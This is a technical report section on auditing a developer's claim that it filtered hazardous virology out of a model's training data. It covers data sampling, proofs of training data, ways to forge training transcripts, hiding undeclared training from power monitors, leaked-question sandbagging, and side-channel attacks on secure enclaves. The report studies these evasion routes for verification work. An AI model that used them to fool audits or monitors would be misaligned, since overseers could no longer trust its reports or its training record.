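A classifier can miss a whole type of hazardous document, so the verifier also needs a sample that does not depend on one. Suppose it reads *n* documents drawn at random from everything Tarn kept and finds no hazardous virology. If a share *p* of the collection is hazardous, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, the bound is approximately

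p = 3/n

To confirm Tarn's limit of 1 in 100,000, the verifier needs to read 300,000 documents without finding a hazardous one. Even then, up to 100,000 of the 10 billion documents could be hazardous.

One virologist would need about three years to read 300,000 documents at a minute each. In practice, a language model would do most of the reading and pass doubtful cases to people. Any reader misses some hazardous documents. If the model and the people together miss 20% of them, the bound loosens to 3/(0.8*n), or 1 in 80,000. The collection could then hold 125,000 hazardous documents, more than Tarn's limit, and the verifier would have to read 375,000 documents to restore the original bound. The verifier can measure the miss rate by adding documents it knows to be hazardous to the sample and counting how many the readers miss.

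The test can also fail to confirm an honest developer's claim. Suppose Tarn's data is ten times cleaner than it claims, with only 10,000 hazardous documents. A sample of 300,000 still has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. A single one raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 100,000, which is too high to confirm Tarn's claim. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the verifier would need a sample of about 475,000 documents that still contained only one hazardous document. The two sides should agree beforehand on when the verifier may enlarge the sample, because a verifier who keeps adding documents until the result supports the claim will too often approve collections with more hazardous documents than claimed.

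Litigants have argued over the same arithmetic. In a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic, the two sides assumed that 6 in 100,000 of the records of prompts and answers would be relevant. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² / (p e²)

where *e* is the margin of error as a fraction of the rate itself. The publishers wanted a margin of 5%, which by their calculation in the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025) took 24.5 million records. Anthropic proposed 25% and 1 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) settled on about 11.3%, which gives 5 million records, of which some 300 should be relevant. Tarn's verifier can manage with far fewer documents because it only needs a ceiling. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 25%, it would need about 6 million.

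These calculations assume that the verifier gets the documents it drew. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the 20 million chat logs in an agreed sample, partly because of deletions and partly because of a processing error. They also allege that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. Replacement distorts a sample whenever the missing records differ from the rest. If 30 of the 300,000 documents in Tarn's sample won't open, they represent about 1 million documents in the collection, ten times the limit. The verifier should count each unreadable document in the sample as hazardous until Tarn recovers it or shows what it was.

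Sampling near the filter's threshold finds mistakes faster, because many of the hazardous documents that got through probably scored just under it. Suppose 25,000 hazardous documents got through, 20,000 of them in a band of 50 million documents immediately below the threshold. A random sample of 300,000 documents from the whole collection would have a 47% chance of containing no hazardous ones. A sample of 30,000 from the band should contain about 12, which the verifier could use to estimate how many are in the whole band.

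The band sample can't replace the general one, however, because a filter that relies on English vocabulary might score a Russian laboratory protocol close to zero, far from the cutoff.

### Testing the filter with planted documents

The verifier can test the filter by submitting documents it knows to be hazardous. If the filter catches 196 out of 200, the catch rate is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to 99.5%.

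The number of hazardous documents that Tarn's filter missed also depends on how many there were to catch. Suppose inspectors sample the 500 million documents that Tarn rejected and estimate that 5 million really were hazardous. At a catch rate of 98%, about 100,000 others got past the filter. At 95% the number would be about 260,000, and at 99.5% about 25,000. So catching 196 out of 200 planted documents isn't enough to show whether Tarn kept to its limit of 100,000. Even 2,000 planted documents with the same catch rate would leave a range from about 70,000 to 140,000.

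Confidence intervals also don't account for the choice of test documents. Published papers full of technical terms are easy for a filter to recognise, so the verifier should include forum posts, bad scans, documents in other languages and long documents with one dangerous passage in the middle, roughly in the proportions it expects on the web.

A filter that rejects everything would catch all 200. The verifier should therefore mix in several thousand ordinary documents from the same sources as Tarn's collection. In the original run, Tarn rejected just under 5% of documents. If the filter now rejects 15% of ordinary documents, somebody has probably made it stricter since.

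The main weakness of the test is that it only measures the filter as it is on the day of the test. Nobody can plant documents in a run that finished a year ago. During that run, Tarn may have used an older classifier or a looser threshold, or a machine may have crashed and let a batch through unscored.

The verifier can check whether the present filter produced the logged scores by running it on documents from the original run, both kept and rejected, and comparing the results with the logs. If the scores agree for 3,000 documents chosen at random, at most about 1 in 1,000 logged scores is likely to differ from what the present filter would give. That would be good evidence against an honest mistake, but not against deliberate deception, since a developer could rewrite its logs to match.

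### Data that may fall outside the inspection

All these numbers describe the files that Tarn made available, and several kinds of training data tend to be missing from them.

Tarn's contract for licensed data may bar it from showing the data to anyone else. Scientific publishers are likely to set such terms, and their journals contain much detailed virology. Tarn could ask the publisher for permission or, if the contract allows it, run the verifier's classifier on the data and report only the counts. At the least, Tarn can usually say which journals and years it licensed, and the verifier can look those up in a library.

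Conversations with users raise privacy problems, but heavy redaction can make them useless as evidence. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the 20 million chat logs before handing them over, and the judge called the result unusable. OpenAI later produced a version with fewer redactions. A classifier suits this kind of data well because it can score every conversation before redaction, so people need to read only a few.

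Synthetic text, written by other models, can bring back what the filter removed. If Tarn used an unfiltered model to write biology exercises, that model may have put hazardous virology in them. The verifier should ask which model wrote each synthetic dataset and whether the text went through the filter. Some of the synthetic text may no longer exist, if the training program generated it as needed and didn't save it.

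Data from later stages of training is the easiest to overlook. The publishers had asked OpenAI about training and fine-tuning, and it offered them pretraining data. Developers may also filter each stage differently, as EleutherAI deliberately did with its weak filter. After pretraining and mid-training, the standard recipe for OLMo 2 adds a set of example answers, a set of preferences between answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model generates much of the text during reinforcement learning, so there may be no finished dataset to sample. The verifier has to inspect the tasks and the programs that grade the model's answers.

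Other datasets may be gone before anyone asks to inspect them. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it had removed two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, well before the inspections began. Tarn should agree to keep every dataset, including the rejected documents, until the verifier has finished.

When part of the training data stays closed, the verifier should report how many documents that part contains. If Tarn withholds 2% of its collection, or 200 million documents, no amount of sampling from the other 98% can show that fewer than 100,000 of the withheld documents are hazardous.

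## Linking the inspected data to the released model

The inspection covered a set of files, but it did not establish that Tarn trained the released model on them. Tarn could have used a different collection, or the inspected one plus a folder of virology papers, and every count from the clean room would still be correct. The verifier therefore needs evidence that Tarn trained Tarn-1 on the inspected data and nothing else.

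### Commitments and training transcripts

A *commitment* fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. Tarn puts the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of, say, 64 characters, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. When Tarn later shows the verifier the file, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the published one. If outsiders might guess the contents, Tarn adds a secret random number to the file before hashing it, so that they can't test their guesses.

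One fingerprint can cover the whole collection. Tarn fingerprints every document, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*. To show that a document belongs to a collection of 10 billion, Tarn supplies the 34 other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one, which take up about a kilobyte. The verifier can run this check in the clean room for every document it draws.

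To show what it did with the data, Tarn also needs a *training transcript*, the ordered record of data, code, settings and checkpoints from the run. The two work together as follows:

1. Before training, Tarn publishes commitments to the data, the code and the settings.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to each one immediately.
3. After training, it commits to the final weights.
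4. The verifier picks segments of the run at random, a segment being the stretch between two checkpoints.
5. For each chosen segment, Tarn hands over the data and the checkpoints from the start and the end. The verifier confirms that they match the commitments.
6. The verifier trains from the first checkpoint on that data and sees whether it arrives at the second.

If Tarn knew before committing which segments the verifier would check, it could run those honestly and invent the rest. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, therefore computes the selection from the commitments and a random number that becomes public only after the commitments are made.

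The verifier also has to confirm that the model at the end of the transcript is the one people use. If Tarn publishes the weights, anyone can compare the download's fingerprint with that of the final weights in the transcript. If Tarn compresses the weights before release, the fingerprints will differ, so the verifier has to repeat the compression before comparing them. If Tarn offers the model only through an interface, the verifier needs either attestation from the hardware that serves it or a cryptographic proof that an output came from the committed weights.

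### The original protocol and its gaps

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined the problem of verifying which data a model was trained on and called a solution a *proof of training data*. The verifier's procedure must accept an honest report of the dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a report of any other dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are far below one half. These bounds must hold even if the developer uses more computing power on the forgery than on the original training.

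A patient forger could train on hazardous data and then look for a clean dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. Earlier research had found two ways to do it. The forger can pick "random" starting weights that are already close to the target, or choose and order the training examples so that each update moves towards it. Choi and colleagues block both by computing the random seed from the data itself:

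s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, r is a random number that the developer picks, and ∘ joins the pieces end to end. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the forger alters one character of one document, both change, so the forger cannot adjust the data gradually until it fits.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheap test to apply to every segment. They found one in the way models briefly memorise what they have just read:

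M(d, W) = (average error of checkpoint W on held-out text) − (error of W on document d)

M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*, then fade. If the verifier samples 1% of the documents in each segment, the low-compute tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. The verifier still has to re-run some segments to get strong evidence.

The researchers simulated four ways of cheating on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, 8.8 billion tokens of text and 18 segments.

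| Cheat | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A large jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data after the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in memorisation |
| Claiming data that the model never saw | Weak memorisation of the missing share |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | A larger change in the weights than usual, and a failed re-run |

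The last row matters most for a removal claim. Memorisation tests can't find undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more computer code to a single segment, and re-running the segment exposed both additions. But hazardous virology would probably be a modest addition, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest addition to a small number of segments.

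Choi and colleagues could not rule out small direct edits to the weights, or a developer hiding extra updates by using a lower learning rate than it reports. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data isn't known in advance. This is a serious gap for any claim that a developer left cyber tasks out of post-training. They present their tests as a first proposal and do not prove that every forgery would fail.

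### How many segments to re-run

Suppose that *m* of the *N* segments in a transcript are false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them at random. The chance of hitting at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ. For a transcript with 10,000 segments:

| False segments | Chance that 300 re-runs include one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,600 |
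| 1 (0.01%) | 3% | 9,500 |

Tarn-1 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so each of the 10,000 segments covers about 1 billion. EleutherAI's longest relearning runs used 300 million tokens. Tarn could fit that much hazardous data into one segment, and 300 random re-runs would have a 3% chance of finding it. Random re-runs are therefore a poor way to detect small additions, though they work well when a developer has trained on a different dataset altogether.

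The verifier can improve its odds of picking a false segment by measuring how much the weights change over each segment and re-running those that stand out. Adding 300 million tokens to one segment would make it 30% longer, which might well show. Tarn could avoid this by spreading the same text evenly, at 30,000 tokens per segment. Any segment the verifier re-ran would then be false, but its data would differ from Tarn's declaration by only 0.003%, and the re-run would have to be precise enough to detect that difference.

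### Why honest runs differ

Two honest training runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round to limited precision after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 101. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order on a graphics processor depends on the hardware, the software and the scheduling, and can vary even between runs on the same machine.

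One remedy is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order, but this slows training. Su and colleagues instead measured how much the results of correctly performed re-runs differed across ten kinds of graphics processor, and rejected only differences larger than that. They compared gradients, which guide how training changes the weights, because a discrepancy can be harder to see in the weights themselves.

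With the strictest threshold and fixed settings, Su and colleagues wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. If the same rate applied to segments, a verifier that re-ran 300 of them would have a 73% chance of at least one false alarm against an honest Tarn, so the verifier should repeat any failed re-run before accusing anyone. With a looser threshold, Su and colleagues had no false alarms in their main attack tests and still caught every attack, including one that changed a single token of the input.

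That result may not carry over to pretraining. Su and colleagues tested further training of existing models, and the largest language model they used had 4 billion weights. A pretraining step covers far more text (about half a million tokens in the GPT-2 experiment), so one extra document changes the gradient much less, and that change could fall within the tolerance.

### What re-running costs

Re-running 300 of 10,000 equal segments takes 3% of the original computation, or $3 million for a run that cost $100 million. Storing the checkpoints is also a burden. If Tarn-1 has 1 trillion weights, each checkpoint takes about 12 terabytes, including the running averages that the training program needs in order to resume, and 10,000 checkpoints take 120 petabytes. Tarn could save fewer checkpoints, but each re-run would then take longer.

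The verifier may not own suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest having the developer re-run a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together, repeating this until the disputed piece is small enough for the verifier to handle. The verifier could instead use a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes for checks between countries. This would also keep Tarn's data off the verifier's machines.

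*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does the re-running during training. At every update, the system adds a compact fingerprint of the weights and data to a signed record, and it immediately repeats a random 1% of the updates. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% on a model with 2 billion weights. In tests, it almost always caught undeclared text that was spread evenly through a run in amounts known to be enough to poison a model. A verifier who holds a particular hazardous paper can also check the record for text from it.

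This is the most promising method for the problem of small additions, because it checks updates one at a time. But we can't assume it works for a model hundreds of times larger. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify that program, and a developer with Tarn's resources would severely test that assumption.

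### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof of training would show that Tarn started from certain committed weights, applied the declared procedure to the committed data, and ended with the committed final weights. The proof would cover every update, so no false segment could go undetected. The verifier would see the procedure but not the data or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof has to encode the training method, which is often a trade secret.

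The main obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning. According to Liu and Sharma, it took just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew only in proportion to size, a model with 1 trillion weights would need up to 28 hours per update. A run of 100,000 updates would take roughly 300 years to prove on the same hardware, though many machines could share the work. A later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

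Proving fine-tuning takes less computation when the developer trains only a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per update, depending on the size of the add-on. A laptop can check the proof of one update in under 10 milliseconds. A developer could use this approach to show that a short fine-tuning run used only the committed data.

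The largest model in these measurements has 13 billion weights, but its proof does not cover training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts that text. Liang, Guo and colleagues estimate 131 seconds per proof by adding up the times for the main operations. Tarn could use such a proof to show that Tarn-1 scores badly on virology without handing over the weights. But a suppressed model would also score badly, and the proof contains no information about the training data.

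Some researchers are more optimistic about proving the training itself. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Even a perfect and free proof would show only which data Tarn used. If Tarn had committed to a collection full of hazardous virology and trained on it exactly as declared, the proof would still be valid, so the verifier would have to sample documents from the collection and read them. Tarn could in principle also prove that the verifier's classifier had scored every document below some threshold, but hazardous documents that the classifier fails to recognize would still pass.

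### Evidence from the model's outputs

If Tarn offers no transcript, the verifier can look for traces of the training data in the model's behaviour. A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it was not trained on. Two papers from November 2026 show how well this method works.

The method in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) requires the probability that the model assigns to each token of a document. It also requires some documents known to be in the training data, to learn which probabilities indicate familiar text, and others known to be absent, to set the false alarm rate. It splits each document into chunks and combines the evidence so that a few strongly familiar passages can outweigh many uninformative ones.

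Researchers tested a method for detecting training data on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training data is public, using scientific papers. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the papers absent from the training data, the method found 15.6% of those the model had trained on. At a 5% false alarm rate, it found 23%. Fine-tuning data can be easier to detect, partly because the auditor can compare the model with the version before fine-tuning. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method found 53% of the medical questions and answers that a smaller model had been fine-tuned on twice.

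A negative test result is therefore weak evidence that a paper was absent from the training data. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarn-1 trained on a certain virology paper, and the test does not flag it. The test does not flag 84.4% of papers in the training data and 99% of other papers, so the verifier's estimate should fall only to 46%.

Testing many papers together helps if a large share of them were in the training data. If the verifier tests 1,000 hazardous papers and the error rates are the same, it should get about 10 flags if Tarn-1 trained on none of them and about 156 if it trained on all of them. If Tarn-1 trained on 10 of them, the expected number is between 11 and 12, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from 10. So this kind of test might reveal that the data wasn't filtered, but not that a filter missed a few papers. The verifier also needs examples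 of known training data, and if Tarn supplies them, it could deliberately mislabel them.

The method in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's text output. The model predicts the next token at chosen points in a document, once with the document alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed before it. The extracts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text. They help less on text from the training data, and may interfere with what the model has memorised. Auditing one dataset takes 100 documents and at most 3,200 queries.

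On 11 open models with up to 14 billion weights, the method detected 89% of the datasets used in training, with 5% false alarms. These were whole datasets, such as a large collection of patents, so the result doesn't show that the method could find scattered documents. The datasets not used in training were newer than the models' training data, and differences between old and new text may have made the task easier.

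The method did not work well on newer commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. Scores for Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate datasets the models had probably been trained on from datasets published in 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as models improve, because a strong model predicts unfamiliar text well too.

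### Watching for undeclared training

A transcript contains only the training that Tarn declares. Measuring electricity use could provide a check that doesn't depend on Tarn's records. A large training run alternates between heavy computation and communication between chips, roughly once a second, and its power draw rises and falls with this cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm through a meter on a building's power supply. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each update, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the detector caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise took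 93% to 267% more computation.

A sensor closer to the chips does better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current supplied to GPUs during permitted work, then flagged readings that looked different. This caught all 188 episodes in which an operator hid training among ordinary use of a model, typically within 3 seconds. But if the operator secretly trains during the initial recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault, so the verifier should supervise that recording.

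These methods suit a cluster that Tarn has declared is for serving customers, where any training is suspicious. They are much less useful on a cluster where Tarn trains models every day, because a power meter can't distinguish training on virology from training on other subjects. Comparing the total computation with the transcript doesn't help much either. Training on 300 million extra tokens would add 0.003% to the computation used to train Tarn-1, far less than a developer is likely to use on failed runs and small experiments.

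*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster. This would be more informative, since an undeclared dataset would have to pass through the device. The design is schematic, however, and does not cover computers that the operator never declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers the same weakness in monitoring declared chips, since an organisation could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster.

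### Models that are already trained

The strongest methods require Tarn to make commitments before or during training. A commitment made afterwards shows only that a file has not changed since then, and Tarn could have spent the previous year preparing a clean dataset and a matching transcript. The crudest forgery takes no effort, because, as Choi and colleagues note, a developer can declare that training started from the final weights.

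For a model like Tarn-1, which finished training a year ago, the verifier should first ask Tarn to commit to all surviving material, including data, code, logs and checkpoints, to prevent further changes during the check. Copies that a cloud provider or other outsider has held since before the inspection are better evidence, because Tarn would have had less opportunity to alter them.

If Tarn kept its checkpoints and the order of its data, the verifier can still run memorisation tests. Choi and colleagues ran them on three Pythia models that had not been trained under their protocol and found the expected peaks, which were clearer in the larger models. Tarn's saved seeds and settings would also allow re-runs. These tests would catch a carelessly assembled transcript and make a convincing forgery hard to produce. But unless the seed was computed from the data, they can't rule out that Tarn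 built a second dataset to fit the same weights.

If the checkpoints are gone, the verifier has only the outputs and the surviving records. It can report what it found in the collection, but it has to rely on Tarn's claim that the collection is linked to Tarn-1.

Tarn can avoid this problem with its next model by fingerprinting the training data and publishing the fingerprint. It should do this before training starts, even if no verifier has asked yet. Fingerprinting 40 terabytes of text at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 11 hours, and publishing the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data.

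## Running tests whose questions must stay secret

The verifier, like Tarn, has secrets to keep. A well-chosen question about hazardous virology can point an attacker to a problem worth solving, and the answer gives them the solution. If Tarn sees the questions, it can also prepare the model for them.

On an ordinary benchmark, leaked questions push scores up. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another that found the resulting inflation grows with model size. But Tarn wants a low score on virology, so an accidental leak into its training data would hurt Tarn. The verifier has to worry that Tarn will use leaked questions deliberately. It could make Tarn-1 unlearn exactly the facts in the questions, or train it to get them wrong, and leave the rest of the model's virology knowledge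 intact.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say a mutual privacy problem exists when a model's owner and its evaluator each need something the other wants to keep private. Here, the verifier needs to run its test on Tarn's weights, which Tarn wants to keep private. The verifier wants to keep its questions secret, but Tarn will want to check them before it accepts a failing score.

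Publishing detailed results can also help attackers. If a report broke down Tarn-1's scores by laboratory step, an attacker would learn which steps the model can help with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has faced this problem since its first year, and explained in November 2024 that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

### Who carries the risk

There are six realistic arrangements, and they put the risk in different places.

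| Arrangement | Risk to the verifier | Risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions go through the developer's interface | The developer can read every question and answer | Little |
| Weights go to the verifier | Little | Theft of the whole model |
| A third party holds both | A leak or mistake by the third party | The same |
| Public questions with hashed answers | Anyone can read the questions and may guess the answers | Little |
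| Government-classified test | Little, if the model runs on government machines | Weights on machines it doesn't control, and a score it can't easily dispute |
| Secure enclave | A flaw in the hardware, or hidden code that leaks | The same |

Most outside evaluators use the developer's interface, so their questions pass through the developer's servers. A contract or a legal duty, such as the one in EU law, can require the developer to switch off logging. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say such measures have long kept test prompts confidential. The evaluator still has to trust the developer to follow the rules and make no mistakes. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only a "semi-private" set, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the risk of sending the fully private set through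 a developer's interface. Tests of AI agents expose even more, because every file the agent opens also passes through the developer's servers.

If the developer sends the weights to the verifier, the weights are at risk of leaking instead of the questions. The developer loses nothing if the weights are already published, but Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave outsiders a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

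A trusted third party could hold both the weights and the questions, but a thief could then steal both from one place, and the third party can also make mistakes. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured third-party test environment for the three incidents it disclosed in July 2026, according to WDEZ.

#### Hashed answers

A verifier can also publish its questions with a hash of each correct answer. Tarn or anyone else can then run the model, hash its answers and compare the hashes. Nobody has to hand over the weights, and the published file contains no hazardous answers.

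Aside from any problems with the questions, the method has two weaknesses. The answer has to match exactly, so "variola virus" fails if the verifier hashed "smallpox virus". Outsiders can also hash every plausible answer until one matches. A graphics processor that computes a billion hashes a second can try a million candidates in about a millisecond. If the verifier chooses a slower hash function that takes a second per guess, one processor would need 12 days, but 1,000 processors would need only 17 minutes. Adding a secret random number, as in a commitment, doesn't help, because testers need that number to check their own answers.

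Hashing therefore suits harmless questions with exact answers that are hard to guess, such as a number with many digits. It is a poor choice for most questions about hazardous virology, because the questions themselves reveal too much and the answers take a paragraph.

#### Government tests

A government can draw on intelligence that no private evaluator has. In October 2024, AISI said one advantage of state evaluators is that they can use national-security information in tests. AISI had already used a private question set that year. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, it asked models more than 600 expert-written questions on biology and chemistry, and compared the models with human experts who could search the web.

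If the questions are classified, the government cannot send them to Tarn's ordinary servers. Tarn would have to bring the weights to a government machine or install its own government-approved machine. This protects the questions well, but Tarn's staff may lack the clearance to examine a question they think is wrong, and outsiders have almost nothing to examine. This approach makes most sense for the few questions that depend on secret intelligence.

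### How an enclave keeps both secrets

A secure enclave lets Tarn and the verifier send secrets to a computer that neither can look inside. Its protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

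Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. A data centre employee who read the memory would see only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

Encryption is no use if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to Tarn, so both sides also need proof of which program is running. *Attestation* supplies it. Using the procedure that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, Tarn and the verifier would proceed as follows:

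1. They agree on all the software the enclave will run, from the operating system to the test program, and list the fingerprint of each layer.
2. One of them starts the enclave. During start-up, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next before passing control to it.
3. Tarn and the verifier each send the enclave a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the fingerprints, and a public key that the enclave has just created. The random number rules out an old report.
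4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprints against its own list.
5. If everything matches, Tarn sends in the weights and the verifier sends in the questions, through encrypted channels tied to the enclave's new public key.
6. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The side that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but it gets no other special powers.

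A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. The software therefore needs *reproducible builds*, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. The code for the lowest layers is secret, so nobody outside the chipmaker can check them this way, and both sides have to trust a company such as Intel or AMD.

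Tarn may not want to show the verifier all the code that runs its model, and the verifier may want to hide how it grades answers. A companion tool to PySyft, the OpenMined software used in the pilots below, lets each side black out parts of its code. The tool checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break these protections. That assumes the chip's secrets stay secret and the agreed software has no exploitable flaw. Researchers have found ways around earlier secure hardware, for example by causing faults in a chip or inferring data from side effects of its operation. Whoever houses the machine has the best opportunity to try such attacks, so Tarn and the verifier should rent a machine from a company that neither of them controls.

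### Two pilots

OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI tried the method in 2024 without using any confidential material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud.

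A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the data, then submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Anthropic and AISI each reviewed and signed the code. The enclave fetched the real files, ran the program, sent the result only to the researcher and shut down.

This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time writing, checking and approving. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to most developers.

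The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google announced in August that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had tested its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see their prompts or the model's replies.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

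The joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, describes the method and gives no scores. It also admits three weaknesses:

- Google could not rebuild the model's software from open-source parts in the time available, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither read nor check against the approved list.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes a private signing key.
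- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud provider and the checker of the attestation. This arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, which was one of the pilot's main aims, but a verifier who suspects the developer of deception would need at least the cloud hosting and the attestation check to be done by others. That should be easier for most developers than it was for Google, because they don't own a cloud business.

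The pilots also differ from a test of a removal claim. Prompts that try to draw out harmful content mostly measure how a model behaves, but Tarn's verifier needs to know what Tarn-1 can do with its safeguards off. The enclave would run that test in the same way, so model size is a bigger difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Tarn-1, if it has 1 trillion weights, would need at least 13 H100s even at one byte per weight. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model.

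### The cost of looking inside the model

Enclaves slow down ordinary use of a model only slightly, but they add more overhead to reading its internal activations. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, measured the difference using GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) published the results for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

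The paper reports a slowdown of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, though its table links only the 33% figure to that model. The times below, apparently from another model, show where the extra time goes.

| Setup | Outside an enclave | Inside | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Normal use with replay switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
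| Reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

To produce one token, a computer's main processor sends the graphics processor hundreds of instructions. Software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool that copies out activations can't run during a replay, so the software has to send every instruction separately. Inside an enclave, the traffic between the two processors is encrypted, which makes each of those extra instructions slower to send.

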